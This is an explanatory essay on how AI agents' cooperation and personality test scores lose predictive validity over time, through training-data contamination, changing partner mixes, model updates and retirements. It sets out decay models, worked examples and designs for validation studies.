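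Models' moral judgments are also partly stable. In *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), a model's most common answer stayed the same across three wordings in only 50 to 75 per cent of dilemmas. But when the dilemmas were ranked by how far the model leaned toward one side over the other, the rankings correlated at least .87 between wordings. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that superficial edits had little effect, but that telling the story from another person's viewpoint, or asking for the explanation before the verdict, systematically changed whom the models blamed. Contreras's results suggest that such shifts may differ between models.

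### Test questions in the training data

A published test can lose validity even if models' dispositions stay the same. Developers train models on text from the internet, which includes well-known questionnaires, their scoring keys and articles about what good scores look like. A later model may then answer as those texts suggest an agreeable respondent would, however it behaves elsewhere. Job interviews have the same weakness once applicants can find the questions and sample answers online.

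In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models for such exposure to four popular questionnaires. When they hid the key word in each question, the models supplied it 39 per cent of the time on average, and GPT-5 did so 79 per cent of the time. The models also scored .94 out of 1 at matching questions to the traits they measure. When asked to produce a particular score, GPT-5 missed by an average of 0.10 points, whereas random answers on a five-point scale would miss by 1.73.

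Not all of this is memory, since a model that understands English can work out that a question about being talkative concerns extraversion. When given only a question's number and asked for its text, the models produced answers that were, on average, no closer to the original than a general definition of the trait would have been. Their ability to hit a target score on request also doesn't prove that they aim for one unasked. The experiment shows that they have enough information to do so, and that a questionnaire can't rule it out.

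Exposure lowers validity if it affects some models' scores more than others', because it then adds differences unrelated to behavior. If these differences increase the variance of the scores by 50%, a validity of .40 falls to .33.

Models may also recognise cooperation games from their training data, since textbooks have discussed the prisoner's dilemma for decades. Affonso replaced "cooperate" and "defect" with neutral letters, but a model can still recognise the payoffs, and GPT-5 Nano justified defecting by calling it the dominant strategy, a textbook term. He has also published his data and intends others to use the same games on future models. A later change in cooperation could then reflect either a new disposition or greater familiarity with the games. Researchers could check by adding unpublished games with the same incentives but unfamiliar stories. If the ranking changes with newer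 models on the published games but not on the unpublished ones, familiarity is the likelier explanation.

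## What happens to a cooperation score when the other agents change?

An AI agent's cooperation score can rise or fall when its partners change, even if the agent stays the same. Many of the models researchers have tested cooperate more with some partners than with others. If a change of partners affects some agents more than others, it can also alter their rank order, and the score then loses validity. This is the AI counterpart of the changing-task explanation.

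### How the mix of partners affects the score

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players play several rounds and can respond to earlier moves. A player who defects gains in that round but may lose later if the partner retaliates. The cooperation score is the percentage of rounds in which an agent cooperates.

If an agent's partners fall into a few types, its expected score is

expected cooperation = p₁ × c₁ + p₂ × c₂ + …

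where p₁ is the share of partners who belong to the first type, c₁ is the agent's cooperation rate with that type, and so on.

Suppose the airline is choosing between two booking agents that will deal with the software agents of hotels and travel companies. Agent A cooperates 70 per cent of the time with everyone. Agent B cooperates 95 per cent of the time with partners that cooperate and 10 per cent of the time with those that defect.

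| Share of partners who cooperate | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | (.80 × 95) + (.20 × 10) = 78% |
| 50% | 70% | (.50 × 95) + (.50 × 10) = 52.5% |

B outranks the other agent in the first market but not in the second, although neither agent has changed. The order flips when about 71 per cent of partners cooperate, because both agents then score 70 per cent. A large change in the mix doesn't always change the ranking, since B would still rank first if the share of cooperators fell from 100 to 75 per cent, even though its score would drop by 21 points.

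With many agents, the loss of validity depends on whether the agents that cooperate most with cooperators also cooperate most with defectors. Suppose the airline tests its agents in a group where 80 per cent of partners cooperate, and the rates of cooperation with cooperators and with defectors vary equally across agents. If it measures everything perfectly, the test score will correlate with later cooperation as follows.

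| Correlation between agents' rates with cooperators and with defectors | Validity if 50% of partners later cooperate | Validity if 20% later cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| .50 | .94 | .79 |
| 0 | .86 | .47 |
| −.50 | .69 | −.04 |

A cooperation score remains useful even when most partners turn hostile if some agents are more cooperative than others whoever their partners are, but it can become worthless if the agents that cooperate most with cooperators are also the harshest with defectors.

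### A separate score for each type of partner

The airline could avoid much of this problem by recording B's two cooperation rates, 95 and 10 per cent, instead of the single score of 78. When the mix of partners changes, it could then update the forecast by putting the new shares into the formula, without repeating the test. Separate rates for each type of partner therefore stay useful longer than a single score.

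Such a table needs more testing than a single score does. With 100 games, a cooperation rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. If the airline divides those games equally among five types of partner, the standard error of each rate is about 11 points. The table also can't predict how an agent will treat an untested type of partner, and it goes out of date if the agent or its partners learn from their encounters.

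### Older models against simple partners

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) reports results that can be used to build such a table. Five models played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against one another and against three simple programs. Mutual cooperation paid each player 8 points and mutual defection paid each 5. If only one player defected, the defector got 10 points and the cooperator got 0. The table shows how often each model cooperated with the programs.

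| Model | Partner always cooperates | Partner always defects | Partner defects once, then cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| text-davinci-002 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| text-davinci-003 | 10% | 60% | 90% |
| Claude 2 | 10% | 20% | 20% |

GPT-4 behaved much like agent B, while text-davinci-003, an earlier OpenAI model, took advantage of a partner who always cooperated. If 80 per cent of partners always cooperated and the rest always defected, GPT-4 would score 82 per cent and text-davinci-003 would score 20 per cent. If only 20 per cent always cooperated, GPT-4 would score 28 per cent and text-davinci-003 would score 50 per cent. The two models would score the same if about 36 per cent of partners always cooperated. These models are now old and the games were short, but the figures show that real models can switch rank when the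 mix of partners changes, as the invented agents did.

The last column shows how hard it is to sort partners into types. The third program cooperates in nine rounds out of ten, so anyone who classified partners by their average cooperation rate would count it as a cooperator. But GPT-4 never cooperated again after the program's first defection, which is exactly how it treated a constant defector. A useful classification has to record when a partner defects as well as how often.

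Akata and colleagues call GPT-4 unforgiving and selfish in these games. "Unforgiving" fits, but "selfish" is only partly right, since GPT-4 cooperated in every round with partners that never defected, including another copy of itself. It did defect throughout a further test in which the researchers told it in advance that its partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate. When they told it instead that the other player might make mistakes, it began to cooperate again after a defection. GPT-4's response therefore depends on what it is told about a partner as well as on what the partner does.

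GPT-4's unforgiving play changed little when the researchers relabeled the options or paid in dollars instead of points, although it cooperated more in two of the versions that paid in coins. It also didn't behave differently in the last round or when they changed the chance that the game would continue. People often cooperate more when they expect to deal with each other again, so their cooperation scores may depend more on the length of the game than GPT-4's did.

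### Newer models and uncooperative partners

More recent models can cooperate at nearly the same rate as one another with cooperative partners but at very different rates with hostile ones. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, each model wrote sets of cooperative, aggressive and neutral strategies, which then played against one another. The table shows how often each model's cooperative strategies cooperated when the model had received a plain description of the game.

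| Model that wrote the strategies | With cooperative strategies | With aggressive strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 29.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100.0% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.9% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 100.0% | 2.6% |

With cooperative partners, the four models' cooperation scores differ by less than 1 percentage point. Because of this severe range restriction, a test that used only such partners could hardly predict which model's agents would cooperate most in a less cooperative market.

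But the second column doesn't give a fair ranking either, because each model's strategies played only against strategies written by the same model. Gemini 3.1 Pro's aggressive strategies cooperated with its cooperative ones 62.9 per cent of the time, while GPT-5.4 Mini's did so only 2.5 per cent of the time. Gemini's cooperative strategies may have scored higher because their opponents cooperated more. To compare the models fairly, researchers need to test all the strategies against the same opponents.

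### Keeping or changing partners

Cooperation can also depend on whether players keep the same partner. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared people and several language models in games with fixed or shuffled partners. People cooperated 56.1 per cent of the time with fixed partners and 28.5 per cent with shuffled ones. Phi, one of the models, cooperated more with shuffled partners (50.0 per cent) than with fixed ones (28.0 per cent).

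Phi was half as cooperative as people with fixed partners but nearly twice as cooperative as people with shuffled partners. An airline that compared Phi with its human staff in long-term relationships could therefore misjudge which would be more cooperative with strangers.

Other models changed less. Qwen cooperated in every round in both conditions, and Gemma's rate fell from 93 to 88 per cent, the largest decrease among the models. All of them were therefore less sensitive than people to losing a regular partner. If a company moved its agents from a few regular suppliers to an open market, any comparison between models and people could go out of date, even if most models kept their ranking.

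### Tests with unfamiliar partners

If the airline can't know which agents its own agent will meet, it can at least test it with partners that the developers have never seen. Researchers developed this approach for agents that learn by trial and error. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), developers could train their agents in an environment for as long as they liked, but without access to the other agents that would appear in the test. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) explains that the test usually mixed these unfamiliar agents with agents from the population being tested. Because the agents had already trained in the environment, the test could isolate how well they coped with new partners.

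*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) describes a 2024 contest that applied the idea to language models. Twenty-five teams submitted agents for settings such as haggling over fruit and organising a strike. Every agent used the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, so they differed only in the software around it, such as instructions and memory. Some tests placed a few outsiders among a majority of copies of the agent, while others placed the agent among a majority of unfamiliar agents.

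In the final test, the agents averaged .426 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measured how well they achieved mutual gains rather than how often they cooperated. Several participants said their agents had scored much higher during development. New partners may have caused part of the drop, but the test also used new scenarios, so the two effects are hard to separate.

The five highest-rated agents and a baseline agent then played one another. The table gives their Elo ratings, which depend, as in chess, on which agents outperform which others.

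| Rank in first stage | Rating in first stage | Rating against the other finalists | Rank among finalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1588 | 1433 | 6 |
| 2 | 1577 | 1538 | 2 |
| 3 | 1566 | 1476 | 4 |
| 4 | 1564 | 1561 | 1 |
| 5 | 1562 | 1533 | 3 |
| 16 (baseline) | 1477 | 1459 | 5 |

The best agent in the first stage came last in the final, below a baseline it had beaten by 111 points. Across the six agents, the rank correlation between the two stages was −.14.

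The first-stage ratings may still have had some predictive value. The first and fifth agents were only 26 points apart, which gives the first about a 54 per cent chance of outperforming the fifth, so some reshuffling was likely even without new partners. The result also depends heavily on the first-stage winner, without which the rank correlation is .50. Six finalists are too few for a reliable estimate, but the winner's fall shows why an employer of such agents shouldn't rely on results against a single set of partners.

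People are slower and more expensive to recruit for a test than software agents, so developers may use language models to stand in for them. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared such simulations with human data from a repeated cooperation game played between neighbours on a network. People varied widely in how readily they cooperated, while simulated populations often varied less or had a differently shaped distribution. The models also followed different rules from people when responding to their neighbours' cooperation.

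The study replaced 20 per cent of the simulated players with agents that acted at random, and suggests that models of human cooperation may need some randomness or inconsistency. An airline that tested its agent only with simulated customers might therefore leave out erratic ones. That omission matters most for an agent that, like GPT-4 in the earlier games, could permanently stop cooperating after one unexpected defection.

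### When successful agents replace unsuccessful ones

So far, the mix of partners has changed for reasons unrelated to the agents' success. In a real market, companies may copy the agents that earn the most and drop the rest. The shares in the formula then depend on how well each type did earlier.

Vallinder and Hughes (2024) simulated this process with a donor game in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*. Twelve agents, all based on the same model, each started with 10 units of a resource. In each of 12 rounds, the agents met in pairs, and one agent in each pair could give units to the other, who received double the amount. No two agents met twice, but a donor could see how generous the recipient had recently been. After each game, the richer half stayed, and six new agents replaced the rest, writing their strategies after reading the survivors' advice. The simulation ran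 for ten generations.

In each model's best run, the share of resources that agents donated rose by an average of 4.35 per cent per generation for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.23 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Flash, and fell by 1.65 per cent for GPT-4o. A cooperation score from the first generation would therefore have described later agents poorly, even though each model's weights stayed the same.

Small differences in initial generosity may have had large effects. In the three Claude runs that developed lasting cooperation, the first generation gave away an average of 50, 53 and 54 per cent. In the two runs that didn't, it gave away 44 and 47 per cent. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a society needs a minimum level of initial generosity. But five runs can't establish this, because even if the starting level had no effect, the three successful runs would have the three highest starting levels one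 time in ten.

The results also depended on the environment. When donors could spend some of their own resources to reduce a recipient's, average wealth rose for Claude agents but fell sharply for Gemini agents, which used punishment in 14.29 per cent of encounters, compared with 0.06 per cent for Claude. The trends kept the same direction when a donation was worth 1.5 or 3 times the amount given instead of double. When donors had less information about past donations, cooperation grew less among Claude agents and didn't grow among Gemini agents. A cooperation score from a market where agents can check one another's records may therefore not hold in an anonymous market.

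Selection may not have caused all of the change. For example, when Claude rewrites the survivors' advice, it may make each new strategy a little more generous, regardless of which strategies succeeded. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) addresses this with a comparison in which strategies pass from one generation to the next without selection. If cooperation changes just as much in that comparison, selection can't be the main cause.

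### Mixed populations and mistakes

Vallinder and Hughes studied populations that used a single model and began with the strategies that model wrote. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) introduced a way to start with different mixtures of cooperative and aggressive agents, and *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* applied it to newer models. Each simulated population had 12 agents. Agents that earned more were more likely to be copied, until only one attitude remained. The table shows how often that attitude was aggressive. "With mistakes" means each move had a 10 per cent chance of turning into its opposite.

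| Model | 4 of 12 start aggressive | 4 of 12, with mistakes | 8 of 12 start aggressive | 8 of 12, with mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
| If success had no effect on copying | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |

Without mistakes, cooperation was resilient even when two-thirds of the agents started aggressive. Aggression then took over much less often than the 67 per cent expected from copying at random. With mistakes, cooperation lost nearly all of this advantage.

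The earlier GPT-4 games suggest one reason. If a partner tries to cooperate but each move has a 10 per cent chance of going wrong, the partner has only a 35 per cent chance of getting through ten rounds without an accidental defection (.90¹⁰). An agent that never forgives a defection will therefore usually end up defecting against a partner that meant to cooperate.

Mistakes can also change which model looks better. When eight agents started aggressive, Claude's populations ended in aggression in 12 per cent of simulations without mistakes, compared with 22 per cent for GPT-5.4 Mini's. With mistakes, the figures were 60 per cent for Claude and 52 per cent for GPT-5.4 Mini. Each figure comes from 500 simulations, so random variation between runs probably doesn't explain the reversal. But all of a model's runs drew on the same 25 strategies for each attitude, and a new set might have produced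 a different ranking.

### Larger groups

Cooperation is harder to sustain in large groups than in pairs. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three models to write "collective" and "selfish" strategies for games with up to 256 players. In one game, every unit a player contributes doubles in value and is then shared equally among all players. A contributor gets back half of each unit in a group of 4, but only .03 of it in a group of 64.

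Large groups also make retaliation less effective. Players could see only how many others had cooperated in the previous round, not who they were, so they couldn't punish a defector without hurting everyone else. A test in pairs may therefore be a poor predictor of how the same model will behave when hundreds of agents share a resource.

Willis and colleagues ran the games with every possible mixture of a model's collective and selfish strategies, from all collective to all selfish. The results extend the response table to whole groups, so a developer can look up the expected outcome for a new mixture instead of relying on a single average. The models wrote the strategies in advance as fixed programs, so developers could also inspect them before use. But such a program can still fail if other players create a situation that its rules don't cover.

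The researchers then simulated 512 users who could copy the model and attitude of more successful peers. In the larger groups, selfish strategies came to dominate and the players did poorly overall. The populations of 12 had cooperative outcomes, but those agents played in pairs, where they could respond directly to a particular partner. The two simulations also used different copying rules and shared only one model, GPT-5.4 Mini, so group size may not be the only reason for the difference. Willis and colleagues designed their simulation to show where such a population tends to end up, not how long that takes.

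## How fast might AI disposition measures lose validity?

Nobody knows how fast AI disposition measures lose validity. No published study seems to have correlated scores on these measures with models' later behavior in deployment at two or more times. The rest of this section therefore gives estimates and describes how a study could measure the rate.

The studies closest to this question compare test scores with behavior, apparently without repeating the comparison later. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) turned statements from psychological questionnaires into 2,300 situations that call for advice. Twenty-five models replied in their own words, and another model judged which of two actions each reply supported. The models' descriptions of themselves differed considerably from the advice they gave. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025)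 compared scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality with models' behavior in real-world tasks. Researchers could use either method to look for decay, but they would need to repeat the comparison at least once.

### How long a model stays in service

A score is useful only while the tested model is in use. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 and removed it from ChatGPT on 14 October, less than six months later, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. Companies could still use it through the API, which lets their own software send requests to the model. In late November, endoflife.date, a community-edited table of software lifetimes, still listed it as active in the API.

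Other recent OpenAI models have also lasted much longer in the API than in ChatGPT. The table combines those two sources with OpenAI's (2026) notice that GPT-5 would leave ChatGPT that February. Some of the API shutdown dates are still in the future.

| Model | Released | Time in ChatGPT | Time in the API |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 16 months | 20 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6 months | 16 months |
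| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 4 months | 17 months |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | under 6 months | no end date announced |

The dates in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* show slightly shorter lifespans. Claude Opus 4.1 lasted 12 months, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was due to last 14.

The most capable model changes more often still. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single capabilities index. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from March 2023. Seventeen models then took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Epoch counted any increase as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error, so some of these changes may not be real. The index also measures capability rather than disposition, but a company that always switched to the most capable model would need a new disposition score every couple of months.

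A validation study can easily take longer than that. Suppose the airline spends a month testing booking agents, six months following them and another month analysing the results. GPT-5.5 would have left ChatGPT before the study ended. If the airline used a model with a 14-month life in the API and started on the day of its release, the model would have six months of service left when the results arrived. If the airline started six months after release, the model would retire on the day the results arrived.

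The airline may need only a few days to measure how a software agent behaves now, because the agent can complete as many negotiations in a day as a person does in a year. But researchers still have to wait six months to find out whether a score predicts behavior that far ahead.

### A decay curve with a floor

In the absence of data, a simple formula at least shows which assumptions matter. Let r₀ be the validity of a score when it is new, f the level at which validity stops falling, and k the speed of the fall. The validity after t months is then

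r(t) = f + (r₀ − f) × exp(−kt)

Only the part above the floor decays. Its half-life, the time it takes to shrink by half, is .693 ÷ k. The average validity over the first T months is

average = f + (r₀ − f) × [1 − exp(−kT)] ÷ (kT)

Suppose a cooperation score has an initial validity of .40 that decays towards a floor of .15, and the part above the floor has a half-life of six months. All three values are invented. The part above the floor falls from .25 to .125 after six months and to .0625 after a year. Validity is therefore .21 after a year and averages .29 over the year. An airline that assumed a constant .40 would overvalue the test by about 40 per cent over that year.

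The half-life makes a large difference to the result, as the next table shows for the same starting value and floor.

| Half-life | Validity after a year | Average over the year | Time until validity falls to .30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | .15 | .21 | 1.5 months |
| 6 months | .21 | .29 | 4.4 months |
| 24 months | .33 | .36 | 17.7 months |

The curve has a plausible mechanism behind it. Suppose that companies replace about 11 per cent of the tested agents each month with newer versions. The old scores have a validity of .40 for agents that still run the tested version and .15 for the replacements, perhaps because developers keep some of their training methods from one version to the next. If both groups have the same average and spread, the validity for all the agents together is

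validity = (share not yet replaced × .40) + (share replaced × .15)

At 11 per cent a month, companies will have replaced half of the agents after six months, which gives the six-month half-life above.

If every company switches on the same day, validity drops in a single step instead. With a switch after six months, validity would be .40 for the first half of the year and .15 for the second. The average of .28 is close to the .29 from the smooth curve, but here the airline could rely on the score until the switch and should test again immediately afterwards.

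A year of data would also provide little evidence about whether validity has a floor. A curve that starts at .40 and decays towards zero with a half-life of 11 months gives the same validity after six months (.28) as the curve with a floor. After a year the two differ by only .02 (.19 and .21). After two years they differ by .08 (.09 and .17), but by then developers will have retired many of the models in the study.

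Validity can also rise. The formula allows for this if f is larger than r₀, as it would be for conscientiousness among the Belgian medical students. The validity of AI disposition measures might rise if companies supervise new agents closely and later give them more freedom, so that the agents' dispositions have more effect on what they do.

### Why human rates don't carry over

The human research gives no standard rate of decay, since Hulin and colleagues' average fall in validity isn't expressed per unit of time. Even a precise human rate would be a poor guide to AI, because the causes of change work differently.

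People change gradually and mostly independently of one another, but an update can change every copy of a model at once. Among 500 airline employees, some will improve while others decline. If the airline instead uses 500 copies of one model and an update makes that model less cooperative, it can't expect any of the copies to offset the decline.

Practice also explains much less, because an agent without memory handles its ten-thousandth call the same way as its first. An agent with memory may change with experience, but how fast it changes depends on what the software stores and how often the company clears it.

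An AI agent's surroundings may change faster than a person's. An airline employee may deal with much the same hotels and travel companies for years, but an AI agent often deals with other software, whose owners can replace it overnight.

The human research is more useful for its methods. *Test validity from a temporal perspective*, an article on validation research in psychology, argues that time should be an explicit part of every measurement of a test or criterion. Researchers who assume that something is stable should say how long they expect it to stay so and give evidence. The article distinguishes four situations, according to whether the predictor and the criterion are stable or changing, and each situation has a counterpart among AI agents.

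| | Behavior in deployment is stable | Behavior in deployment changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Test score is stable** | The same version does the same work with the same partners | The same version meets new partners |
| **Test score changes** | A new version has learned the published game but otherwise behaves as before | A new version behaves differently in both the game and the job |

A developer who publishes a cooperation score could follow the article's advice by adding the test date, the exact model version and how long the score should hold. In the bottom left case, a new score would be misleading because only the model's familiarity with the game has changed. In the top right case, a new score from the same game would match the old one even though the agent's behavior at work has changed.

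### Drift in deployed prediction models

Models that make predictions in daily use, such as which passengers will miss their flights, can also become less accurate. Engineers distinguish two ways this can happen. In *covariate shift*, the mix of cases changes, but the relation between a case's features and its outcome stays the same. In *concept drift*, that relation changes.

Suppose the airline's model is right about 95 per cent of leisure travellers and 80 per cent of business travellers. If a fifth of passengers travel on business, its overall accuracy is 92 per cent. If the share of business travellers then doubles, which is an example of covariate shift, overall accuracy falls to 89 per cent, although the model is as accurate as before for each group.

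Alternatively, the share of business travellers stays at a fifth, but the airline starts to charge for missed flights. Business travellers change their habits, and the model now predicts only 65 per cent of them correctly. Overall accuracy again falls to 89 per cent, this time because of concept drift. The airline can tell the two causes apart only by checking the model's accuracy for each group separately.

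The airline can detect covariate shift from the bookings alone, but it can detect concept drift only once it knows who turned up. After covariate shift, it can correct its estimate of accuracy by recalculating it with the new shares. After concept drift, it needs new outcomes and probably a new model.

A cooperation score can go out of date in two ways. A change in the mix of partners resembles covariate shift, as long as the agent treats each type of partner as before. If the agent starts to treat the same partners differently, perhaps after an update, the change resembles concept drift.

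The comparison doesn't give a rate of decay, though. The accuracy of a prediction model is an average over thousands of cases. With 5,000 passengers, an accuracy of 92 per cent has a standard error of only .4 percentage points, so the airline would soon notice a fall of 3 points. The validity of a disposition measure, however, is a correlation across perhaps only a few dozen AI models. A prediction model can also lose accuracy while the ranking of competing models stays the same.

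### A study that separates the causes

To measure and explain decay, researchers would have to vary the test date, the deployment date, the model version and the mix of partners. This extends the design Dahlke and colleagues used for students, which varied only the dates of the test and the grades.

Suppose researchers choose 20 product lines, such as one developer's small models. In January they test the current version of each with a cooperation game, and in February they record how it behaves at work. By July every developer has released a new version. The researchers test the old versions again and the new ones for the first time, then record how both behave at work in August. In both February and August, each agent works with two groups of partners, one mostly cooperative and one mostly uncooperative. The table gives invented validities for six of the possible combinations.

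| | Version and month of test | Version and month of deployment | Partners | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Old, January | Old, February | Mostly cooperative | .40 |
| B | Old, January | Old, August | Mostly cooperative | .36 |
| C | Old, July | Old, August | Mostly cooperative | .36 |
| D | Old, January | New, August | Mostly cooperative | .22 |
| E | New, July | New, August | Mostly cooperative | .35 |
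| F | Old, January | Old, August | Mostly uncooperative | .25 |

*Age of the score.* B and C concern the same behavior and differ only in when the researchers ran the test. Validity is .36 in both, so the older score has lost no validity with age, as expected if the weights are frozen. A higher validity in C could have meant that the provider had changed the software around the model or that the July test contained less error.

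In A and C the version is the same and the score is one month old. The drop of .04 must therefore come from changes in the work itself, such as new customers or new tools.

B and D use the same scores, month and partners, but D follows the new versions. The update therefore lowered the validity of the old scores by .14.

*Retesting.* E, which uses fresh scores for the new versions, recovers .13 of that loss. The game therefore still measures something that matters, and the old scores were out of date. If E were also .22, retesting would not help and the airline would need a different test.

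*Partners.* B and F differ only in the partners, which account for a drop of .11.

The other combinations would show whether these effects depend on one another. For instance, an update might matter more among uncooperative partners. Some combinations are impossible, because nobody can test a version in January if it comes out in July.

The researchers should assign partners to agents at random. If the airline sends its most cooperative agents to its friendliest partners, researchers can't separate the partners' effect from differences between the agents. They should also run the test and observe the behavior in separate sessions. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) warns that a questionnaire can influence what a model does later in the same session, so a correlation may reflect that influence instead of a disposition. When researchers know in advance which behavior interests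 them, the paper recommends asking about that behavior rather than using the Big Five. An airline that wants to predict whether an agent will honor a provisional booking should ask about or simulate that situation instead of measuring agreeableness.

The hardest practical requirement is to keep the old versions running until August. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model from the API, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. For specialised variants, it promises only three months. Anthropic promises at least 60 days and acknowledges that retirements end researchers' access to models they need for ongoing and comparative studies. It has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models and hopes to make those models publicly available again, so researchers may eventually be able to retest them. Models with openly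 available weights are safer for a long study because researchers can store a copy and run it on their own computers, though the results might not apply to the proprietary models that many companies use.

Test conditions can change as well. Researchers often use a setting called temperature to control how randomly a model chooses its words. Anthropic removed this setting from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, and recent Claude models had already accepted only the default value. Researchers who had tested older models at a low temperature could not repeat the test on the new ones under the same conditions. OpenAI scheduled its evaluation tools to shut down on 30 November 2026, so researchers who kept their tests there had to move them.

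### Too few models

Even a well-designed study would have too few models to measure decay precisely. Suppose a cooperation score correlates .40 with later behavior across 20 models. On Fisher's z scale this is .424, with a standard error of 1 ÷ √(20 − 3), or .243. The 95 per cent interval is −.052 to .899, which converts back to correlations of −.05 and .72. The true correlation could therefore be zero, or higher than the correlation between any hiring test and job performance.

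| Number of independent models | 95 per cent interval for an observed validity of .40 |
|---|---|
| 10 | −.31 to .82 |
| 20 | −.05 to .72 |
| 56 | .15 to .60 |
| 150 | .26 to .53 |

The first and third rows match a real study. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) assessed 56 models. That sample is large by current standards, but the paper describes it as small for measuring individual differences. Only ten of the models were proprietary, too few for standard statistical tests, though they covered most of the proprietary models then available. An airline that tested nearly the whole market would still have to consider sampling error, because it wants to predict how the next models will behave, and they aren't in the sample.

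A fall in validity is even harder to detect than validity itself. On the illustrative curve, validity falls from .40 to .21 in a year. If the models' behavior at the two times correlates .60, a study of 20 models would have about a 15 per cent chance of finding a significant difference. A study would need roughly 155 models for an 80 per cent chance. Epoch's index covers only 168 models released since the start of 2023, and developers have already retired some of them.

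These figures assume that the models are independent, which they aren't. Suppose the 20 models come from five developers, four from each, and that models from the same developer correlate .70 with one another both on the test and in their behavior. The sample is then worth roughly

20 ÷ [1 + (3 × .70 × .70)] = 8 independent models

and the interval widens to about −.42 to .86. The correlation may then reflect little more than a difference between two or three companies. If one developer trains all its models to be polite and also happens to sell them mainly to friendly customers, politeness will seem to predict cooperation even if it has no effect.

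Running each model through more games won't solve this, because it reduces the error in each model's score but leaves the sample at 20 models.

### Working with small samples

If 15 companies, such as airlines, used the same game, recorded the exact version of each agent and measured the same behavior afterwards, they could combine their data as Hulin and colleagues did. They would learn more by using different models, since 15 reports on the same three models would mostly repeat the same information. Each company would also have to report when the game failed to predict behavior, or the pooled validity estimate would be too high.

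Researchers can also follow each product line from version to version and correlate the change in its score with the change in its behavior. For example, they can check whether a product line that becomes 20 points less cooperative in the game also becomes less cooperative at work. This comparison removes lasting differences between developers. But a change combines the errors of two measurements, so each measurement has to be very reliable.

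An airline choosing between two or three agents can test the game's predictions without calculating a correlation. It can use an agent's rates with each type of partner to forecast how often that agent will cooperate next month, then check the forecast. If it predicts 78 per cent and observes 74, the error is 4 percentage points. After a few months it will know how large its errors usually are and whether they are growing. The airline can do this with a single agent, but the results won't show whether the game is a valid measure for models in general.

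### When to retest

Because models often change in steps, it makes sense to retest them after particular events, especially the release of a new version, as well as at fixed intervals. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on the old and new models and compare their outputs, speed and cost before switching. An airline could add its cooperation game to that comparison while both versions are still available.

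Some updates are easier to miss because the model keeps its name. According to Releasebot, OpenAI adjusted the tone of GPT-5.3 Instant on 16 March 2026, 13 days after releasing it. In May it changed the style of GPT-5.5 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API. In October it made GPT-6 less flattering for people on its free plan but left the main GPT-6 model unchanged for Plus and Pro subscribers, so two people who both thought they were using GPT-6 could have seen different behavior. Such changes may not affect cooperation, but the airline can't know without testing.

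Software can also switch models on its own. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* says that users who had selected "Latest" moved to GPT-6 automatically, and that ChatGPT may continue with another model when someone reaches a usage limit. An airline should therefore choose a fixed version where it can and record which model handled each conversation, or it may attribute one model's behavior to another.

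A retest is also needed when the company itself changes the prompt, tools or memory, when unfamiliar partners appear, or when familiar partners adopt new tactics. If only the mix of familiar partners changes, the airline can recalculate its forecast instead of retesting.

Retesting at fixed intervals guards against unannounced changes. On the illustrative curve, validity falls to .30 after 4.4 months. If the airline retested every 4.4 months and each retest restored validity to the full .40, validity would average .35, compared with .29 over a year with a single test. With a half-life of two months, the airline would have to retest every six weeks to get the same average.

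A short weekly test can show when a full one is due. With 400 games a week, a cooperation rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, and the difference between two weeks has a standard error of 3.5 points. If the airline investigates only changes of more than 11 points, chance will cause a false alarm in about one comparison in 500.

A steady weekly score shows only that the agent still plays the game the same way. The airline also has to check a random sample of real negotiations, because the agent's partners or work may have changed.
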